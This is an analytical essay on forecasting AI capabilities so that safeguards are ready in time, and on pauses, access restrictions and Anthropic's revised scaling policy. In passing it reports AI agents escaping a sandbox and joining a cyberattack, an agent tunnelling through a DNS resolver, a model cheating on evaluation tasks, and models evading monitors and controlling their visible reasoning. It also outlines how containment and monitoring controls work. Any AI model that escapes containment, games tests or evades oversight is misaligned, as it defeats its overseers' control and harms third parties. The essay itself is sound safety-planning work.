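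Finishing a safeguard early costs money. A shielded data centre ties up capital, and its chips may be outdated by the time it is needed. Some running costs start only when the developer switches the safeguard on. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. A developer can build and test such a system early, then leave parts of it switched off until a later trigger fires. But it can't recover the time lost to a pause, which may let competitors catch up. This is a good reason to require a higher probability of the predicted capability for a pause than for preparation.

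Credibility is harder to protect. Managers who have paid for two safeguards before they were needed may resist a third, and critics may take a quiet year as proof that the forecasters exaggerated. A developer can limit the damage by announcing q beforehand and explaining that it expects most alarms to come early. It should also report a probability, such as "a 20 percent chance within a year", which can be judged over many forecasts, rather than an unqualified warning that would look wrong after the first quiet year.

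## How well can capabilities be forecast a year ahead?

A forecast-based trigger needs predictions about 6 to 24 months ahead, because many safeguards take that long to build. At that range, forecasters have predicted average benchmark scores fairly well, but their predicted dates have sometimes been wrong by most of a year. For one ability, most experts were wrong by more than five years. Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would progress, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

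Forecasters mainly use three methods. They extend a trend in past results, predict scores statistically from other measurements, or ask experts.

### Extending a trend

METR's first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated in March 2025 that the length of task models could complete was doubling every seven months. METR also noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x/year* points out that this was based on only six data points.

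Someone who trusted the seven-month trend in April 2025 would have started from OpenAI's new model o3. Its horizon was 1 hour 32 minutes, according to the forum user tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*. A 12-hour horizon was about three doublings away:

7 × log<sub>2</sub>(12 / 1.53) = 21 months.

The forecast date would therefore have been January 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, eleven months sooner. A doubling time of four months would have given a forecast of April 2026, two months too late.

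The true error may be smaller, because METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements. If Opus 4.6's true time horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, the seven-month forecast was less than three months late. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied increase over a year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

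Adjusting a trend-based forecast by judgement does not reliably improve it. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance of it being between about 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours, and Cotra had raised the estimate in case progress was speeding up. Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra considered 24 hours much too low and guessed over 100 hours. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the January median was too low and the March correction was too high, although METR had changed its tasks again by then.

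Other forecasters have changed direction after a single surprise. In the AI 2027 scenario, models score 85 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August 2025. The actual best score was 75 percent, and tdko took GPT-5's modest time horizon as strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating curve. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also shifted towards slower progress. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes several models in a row that beat expectations.

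The AI 2027 forecasters had also moved their dates earlier by November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right, AI is speeding up the company's research as much as the AI 2027 scenario had projected for five months later. A developer that reset its trigger after each of these surprises would have delayed work in 2025 and rushed it in 2026.

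Forecasts of a slowdown have not been more accurate so far. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of computing costs. In November 2026, Faisal reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

A forecast also can't be checked more precisely than capabilities can be measured. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. At one doubling every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest equals about 18 months of progress.

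### Predicting scores from other measurements

Early research on scaling showed that training computation predicts a model's average performance. Companies now rarely publish how much computation they use, so later forecasters have looked for substitutes. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods, four of which work in two steps:

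1. Draw a straight line through the best models so far, to predict general ability from release date or training computation.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts general ability into a score on a particular benchmark.

One measure of general ability was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers. The other was a common factor, a single number that explains most of the differences between models across many benchmarks.

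The test of the methods used 38 models and six benchmarks. Each method was fitted to older models and used to predict the scores of newer ones. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for the best models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
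| Through the common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Of the methods Pimpale and colleagues tested, the most accurate used release date to predict a common capability factor, then used that factor to predict performance. For their real forecasts they used the Elo rating instead, because it was available for almost all leading models. Some of their test periods were only two months long, so the errors are weak evidence of accuracy a year ahead.

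The February 2025 forecasts were for 11 months ahead. "Basic setup" means the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues gave every model, and "best setup" means the strongest published results.

| Benchmark | January 2026, basic setup | January 2026, best setup | Strong performance expected (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
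| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.73 | No forecast | Expert baseline of 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The software forecast was slightly too high. Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the January figure and within the method's usual error. The hacking forecast was too low, since Anthropic had already reported 76.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn, though that score allowed ten attempts at each task. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for models that improve by reasoning for longer.

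A small error in a forecast score can put the predicted date off by months. In the software forecast, the score takes about two months to rise the last three points, from 87 to 90 percent, so a six-point error near the top of the curve corresponds to an error of several months.

The intervals matter more to a developer than the central dates. For Cybench, the forecast's central date was December 2026, with a 2.5 percent chance that models would reach 90 percent before April 2026. If a safeguard takes 12 months to implement, a developer willing to accept at most that chance of being late would have had to start by April 2025, two months after the forecast appeared. For AI research, the interval is almost eight years wide, and the same developer would already have been too late when the forecast appeared.

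### Asking experts

The largest recorded forecasting miss concerns biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents were asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions, developed with 57 virologists, about solving problems in practical laboratory work.

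Most participants did not expect a match until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that o3 had achieved one by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Part of this error was about what models could already do. A model that matches top virologists within months of a survey is probably already close to them when the survey takes place, and the institute itself concluded that experts were underestimating current models. Organisers can easily reduce this part of the error by testing the latest models first and showing participants the results.

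A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters, had similar results for AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that now have answers. On three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that this would happen by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent.

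The participants expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world got, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no evidence that the median beat simply extending the current trend. The institute notes that simple methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

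The institute's more recent panel, which is surveyed every month, had a chance to avoid this mistake by starting from current data. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026, of the longest task that a model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The best previous result was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

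The panel also predicted when a model would manage eight-hour tasks with the same reliability. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Extending METR's trend from the Mythos result, with a doubling time of 131 days, gives November 2026. The trend could prove less accurate than the forecasts, but a developer relying only on the experts would plan for a date more than three years after November 2026.

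### How fast a score can rise

A benchmark score can go from poor to good in little more than a year. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, was about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026).

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the second benchmark, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a success rate of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

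Scores that follow an S-shaped curve are easier to compare as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, and 90 percent means 9 to 1. On such a curve, the odds double at regular intervals.

| Benchmark | Rise | Odds doubled about every | Time from 10% to 90% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% to 97.6% in 14 months | 1.5 months | 9 months |
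| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months | 2.7 months | 17 months |

If a dangerous ability followed the first curve, with the trigger set at 10 percent and the danger level at 90 percent, a response that took eight months would be finished just in time, and one that took 12 months would be three months late. These figures are rough because each rests on only two scores, and Epoch AI changed the FrontierMath problems between them.

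Forecasters did not expect AI scores in mathematics to rise so steeply. In a May 2026 copy of Manifold's play-money market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, bettors put a 57 percent chance on the best score at the end of the year being between 60 and 80 percent, and only a 4 percent chance on 90 percent or more. GPT-6 Astra scored in that top range about four months later. The organisers of an earlier Manifold market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, had to set new ranges because AI had already exceeded expectations. The Remote Labor Index had no past scores when it appeared, so forecasters had no trend to extend.

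### Why a benchmark forecast is not a forecast of danger

Even a perfect forecast of the virology test result would not have given the date when AI became dangerous, because answering such questions is easier than making a weapon. OpenAI rated o3 below its High level in biology, although the model matched top virologists on the test.

What people can do with a model depends on the user as well as the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people with little biology training access to language models for computer-based tasks. With this access, the novices could perform at or above expert level, but the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. A forecast of the models' scores would have overstated what these users could achieve.

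Laboratory skill is a closer measure of the danger, but still an imperfect one. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do molecular biology in a real laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts about a future repeat of the trial. Forecasters thought that if the repeat found that models made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely.

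Benchmarks may also overstate how well AI handles ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. In one reconstruction, the best models of 1 September 2026 complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent success. OpenAI's estimate for its own work is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9, so the reconstructed figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models on both measures.

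This is a good reason not to assume that AI will be able to automate a whole job by the date it reaches a benchmark. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can choose the tasks AI does best and try repeatedly, and a hacking attempt needs to succeed only once.

### Why one ability is harder to date than an average

A time horizon is an average over many tasks, and a model's success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR estimates GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who had predicted its horizon exactly still could not have known which of these tasks it could do.

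Averages are easier to predict because errors partly cancel out. Suppose a forecaster dates 100 abilities, with a typical error of 12 months for each, and the errors are independent. The typical error for the average date is

12 / √100 = 1.2 months.

Real errors are correlated, since a general speed-up brings many abilities forward together, so the average would be less accurate than this. But a danger may depend on one ability, and the forecast for that ability still has its full 12-month error. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work in which training computation predicted combined performance on a large set of tasks, but not performance on individual tasks.

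An ability can also seem to arrive suddenly when it requires several steps in a row. If a task has five steps and a model's success at each rises from 50 to 90 percent, its success at the whole task rises from

0.5<sup>5</sup> = 3 percent to 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 59 percent.

A developer that measures only complete successes on a multi-step task would see scores stay near zero for a long time and then rise rapidly. Testing each step separately gives a smoother trend to extrapolate. This works only if the developer knows the steps and a model cannot skip the hardest one.

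### Errors that use up warning time

The table shows the direction of the main errors. "Too late" means that the forecast date was later than the actual one.

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend from April 2025: 12-hour tasks in January 2027 | February 2026 | 11 months too late |
| Biology survey: match with top virologists after 2030 | By April 2025 | More than five years too late |
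| Expert panel: 80 percent success on 3.4-hour tasks at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Over six months too late, if progress continued |
| Pimpale and colleagues: 66% on Cybench in January 2026 | 76.5% by autumn 2025, with ten attempts | At least three months too late |
| Pimpale and colleagues: 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 | About 81% | Slightly too early |
| AI 2027: 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | 75% | Too early |

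If a forecast predicts a dangerous capability later than it actually arrives, the developer has less time to prepare. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to implement and the developer expects to need it in January 2027, so it starts work in January 2026. If the capability arrives in February 2026, the developer has had only about a month. A forecast that is too early makes the developer spend money on the safeguard sooner than necessary, but the safeguard is ready in time.

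The biology survey gives an idea of how much risk late safeguards could add. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protection against jailbreaks and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent. By these figures, each year without the two measures adds 0.85 percentage points to the risk, or about one chance in 118. The experts' poor record of predicting dates is a reason to treat these estimates cautiously too.

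A developer can protect itself against moderate errors by acting at a lower probability. Suppose that a 12-hour horizon is the danger level and the safeguard takes 12 months. The developer takes January 2027 from the seven-month trend as its median forecast, with the spread of 0.5 used earlier. The probability rule would have given these dates:

| Accepted chance of being late (q) | Work starts | Safeguard ready | Compared with February 2026 |
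|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | January 2026 | January 2027 | 11 months late |
| 20% | June 2025 | June 2026 | Over four months late |
| 10% | February 2025 | February 2026 | About on time |
| 5% | September 2024 | September 2025 | Over four months early |

No reasonable margin would have corrected the virology forecast. The end of 2030 was 68 months away in April 2025. Even with a spread of 1 and a q of 5 percent, a developer following the rule would start work on a 12-month safeguard only when the median forecast was 62 months away. A developer that asked only these experts would not have started, although a model had already passed the test. Testing current models would have revealed the mistake immediately, so a developer should do that before asking anyone for a date. Where a measured trend exists, it should also calculate a date from a recent doubling time, and use the earlier of the two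 dates to decide when to start work.

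## What can be done when a safeguard will not be ready in time?

Some forecasts will be wrong by more than any reasonable margin, so some developers will approach the danger level with an unfinished safeguard. They can pause, restrict access to the model, or rely on slow work they did in advance. They can also drop the trigger and work towards published dates instead, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

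| Response | What it buys | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Time to finish the safeguard before the developer's own models become dangerous | Research, revenue and position against competitors | The safeguard needs years, or competitors carry on |
| Restrict access | Months, until someone else offers the same ability | Revenue, and benefits to legitimate users | The danger comes from stolen weights or from use inside the company |
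| Prepare slow parts in advance | A shorter response time later | Money spent before anyone knows whether it was necessary | The threat changes, or the preparation lapses |
| Drop the trigger and publish dates | A realistic plan with a public record | The promise that development will wait for the safeguard | The capability arrives before the date |

### Pausing

A pause has to last for the response time minus the warning time. For the hypothetical developer in the first section, that was 8 − 4 = 4 months. A developer with the same warning and no preparation for SL5 would have to pause for 44 − 4 = 40 months. A company might remain a leading developer after a 4-month pause, but probably not after a 40-month one.

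OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were much shorter than either. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July, thousands of the company's AI agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, and hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy next, and put its largest planned run on hold. It announced these steps on 18 August.

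The new controls soon failed. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. This time it published its condition for resuming, which was to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack its own system again. Under a condition like this, the pause lasts until the repair has been made and tested.

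The two pauses lasted about 25 days in all. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about 14 percent in 25 days, so OpenAI gave up little progress. The pauses gave it time to change software and network settings, but 25 days would be far too short for construction or staff vetting.

OpenAI described its revised controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without an internet connection, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary surrounds the whole cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out. A model must pass one safety review before staff can use it for ordinary work and another before release. If the evidence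 is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or cancel the release.

The company also reported that in September its monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had written that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. Staff still have to decide on a pause, but OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now halts a model's output within 35 seconds of that decision.

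Anthropic initially saw no need to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Anthropic supported this argument with a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay of its own. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. That article and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describe a delay to the model's release, but *Anthropic Pushes Back Training of Newest AI Model by Six Weeks* (The San Francisco Focal,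 2026) reports a delay to training. The difference matters because only a delay in training also protects against theft of the weights.

### Restricting access

Withholding a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, keeps its abilities from most attackers until they can get similar abilities elsewhere. A rough estimate of that delay is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October.

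Withholding a model provides more time if it is better than anything the public can use. If it is two months ahead of the best public model, a three-month lag becomes about five months. The time is shorter if a competitor releases an equally capable closed model with weak filters, and it runs out immediately if someone steals the weights.

Applying the cybersecurity lag to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, suggests that attackers could have downloaded a model with similar hacking skills by October or early November. Anthropic's new filters were in place well before then, nine weeks after the announcement. A prepared developer that needs eight months to implement SL5 would have secured its weights too late to keep those skills from attackers, although SL5 would still protect its newer models.

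Defenders also have to use the time well. The software flaws that Anthropic's partners fixed with Mythos will stay fixed after open-weight models catch up. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI has its own restricted programmes, Daybreak for vetted security professionals and Rosalind for the life sciences.

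Restricting customers' access costs the developer revenue, and people with good reasons to use the model have to go without it or apply for access. These restrictions do nothing about risks inside the company. When OpenAI's staff begin using a new model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI describes this step as a major change in risk.

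### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 24 February 2026, replaced the promise to pause when safeguards were late with three measures. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models, including important internal ones. Finally, it lists safeguards that it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but it does not promise to adopt them alone.

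*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that the new policy keeps Anthropic's ASL-3 protections as an unconditional commitment. But SL4, which Anthropic would previously have needed for more capable models, is now only an industry recommendation. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The new policy also specifies safeguards for only one capability level ahead instead of two, which gives less notice of what to build.

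Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If it stopped while others continued, less careful developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. A simple example shows how this works. Suppose the leading developer pauses for four months and its closest competitor is two months behind. The first dangerous model arrives two months later than it otherwise would have, and the competitor owns it. If the leader pauses for 40 months, the world still gains only two:

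delay for the world = the shorter of the pause and the leader's head start.

A developer that pauses alone can still reduce risk, because there is one fewer dangerous model to steal or misuse while the pause lasts. Total risk rises only if the influence a competitor gains does more harm than the pause prevents, and nobody can confidently calculate whether it will.

The second reason is that one company may be unable to build the strongest security in time. Karnofsky (2026) defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the new policy, so he is defending his own decision. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Most people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. Karnofsky sees no plausible way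 to do this in time without pausing, potentially for years, or limiting deployment so much that the effect is similar.

He adds that the promise distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop, so staff felt great pressure to conclude that it had not. He does not think they gave in, but a trigger is less useful if the people who read the test results fear the consequences of it firing.

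Karnofsky also does not expect a lone pause to persuade governments to act. There is a "grey zone", which could last a long time, in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after it activated ASL-3 as a precaution, even after a large randomised trial. A company that paused on such evidence might appear to be raising a false alarm.

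Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because an escape clause let it relax its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund suggest commitments it could easily have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

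Other critics are harsher. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges that argument itself. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the dropped promise, and the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

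In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers must slow down and proposes laws to govern the pace. Such laws would address the collective action problem directly, because competitors would have to slow down too.

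The collective action argument is convincing against a promise to stop for years, but much weaker against a pause of a few weeks. A pause that short may not exceed the company's lead over its competitors, and OpenAI went through two without obvious lasting damage. Anthropic could have promised to pause for up to, say, three months when a safeguard was late. Its six-week delay in November suggests that it can tolerate such a pause, but outsiders could not have relied on that delay because Anthropic never promised it.

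### Has Anthropic met its published dates?

Karnofsky's case for the roadmap depends on whether public goals can push a company as hard as the threat of a pause. He largely credits the old policy with getting researchers to prioritize the Constitutional Classifiers. He thinks the pressure came mainly from everyone in the company knowing that leaders had publicly backed the goal, and that such goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

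The record so far is short. The table combines Anthropic's current roadmap (2026) with the archive of past goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

| Goal | Original target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March |
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Reported complete on 2 April |
| List what extreme security would require, with costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then met "broadly" |
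| Prototype to verify which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Finished on time |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published principles for its models | 1 October 2026 | Partly met; retired 19 October |
| Automated attacks on filters that outperform outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic met four of the six original dates, if the one-day difference on the research projects only reflects when it posted the update. The goal closest to SL5 was delayed by four and a half months. Anthropic explained that it had moved staff to more general security improvements, which it expected to reduce risk more. This may have been the right choice. Still, a similar delay could have held up a model under the old policy, whereas under the roadmap it only led to a new date.

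In its October update on that project, Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes to measure how much extreme security would slow its researchers, but had not concentrated on the physical controls in the original plan. It had also explored which systems would take longest to change for work on an isolated network, but it gave no lead times for them.

The roadmap gives some building times, which the safety frameworks do not. On 19 February, Anthropic set a goal of automating attacks on its filters, and it finished on 6 October, about seven and a half months later. The resulting system could shorten other lead times. It matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's biological weapons filters. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the outside testers had weeks or months. If this holds for new filters, Anthropic could save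 much of the two months that outsiders spent attacking its first classifiers.

A published target date for a safeguard can still be too late. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the target date for its broadest security goal, a long list of improvements to protect its weights and training, is 1 July 2027. If the early forecast is right, Anthropic could meet that date and still be several months late. A trigger tied to capability would at least make the conflict visible, because the deadline would move with the forecast.

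### The costs of starting too early

Starting everything years ahead would avoid most of these problems, but very early triggers have drawbacks too, most obviously wasted money. Anthropic checked samples of its training data against Claude's constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing so routinely. A shielded data centre would be much more expensive to abandon than that experiment was. Karnofsky describes preparation for the highest levels of security as a choice between gradual improvement and "Hail Marys", long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort.

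Strict security also slows research for as long as it is switched on. OpenAI reports that its new controls were very costly and delayed frontier research. If SL5 slowed a company's research by a quarter and the company activated it a year too early, the company would lose three months of progress for no benefit. This is another reason why a very early trigger should start only the preparation.

A developer that starts too early may also build for the wrong threat. In February, Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from version 3.0, having previously kept them under assessment. Six weeks later, in April, it withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. Anyone who had designed detailed safeguards from the February list of risks would have left out hacking. Karnofsky similarly worries that ASL-3's focus on stolen weights may have drawn effort away from many small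 improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks.

A safeguard aimed at the right threat can still become less effective over time. Many developers monitor the reasoning that models write out before they act, looking for signs of bad intentions. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. No other method can yet fully replace monitoring visible reasoning. A developer that finished its monitoring in 2024 and did not update it would now have a weaker safeguard than it had then.

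These objections are strongest against detailed safeguards, many of which are quick to build. A developer can write the rules for a filter a few months before it needs them, when it knows what the model can do. Shielded buildings and staff vetting take years, but they are useful against many threats. The same is true of central records of what models do and a reliable way to stop them. OpenAI's monitoring already covers visible reasoning and tool use, and it includes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity. If visible reasoning becomes useless, the company will have to replace that part, but it can keep the alerts, the staff on call and the Control Room.

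A general measure such as network isolation can remain useful when the threat changes. RAND recommended it in 2024 mainly to protect model weights from theft, and in 2026 OpenAI needed it to keep its own models from getting out. A company that had already isolated its network to prevent theft would have had less work to do to contain its models, though it would still have had to find weak points such as the DNS resolver.

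Developers can therefore begin early on general measures that are slow to implement, and leave quick, specific ones until later. Secure AI chips do not fit this rule because they are both slow and specific. A developer can ask chip makers for broadly useful features, such as encrypted links and protected memory, and leave as much as possible to software that it can change later. If a detail has to be built into the hardware, the developer must either guess it early or risk a long pause.
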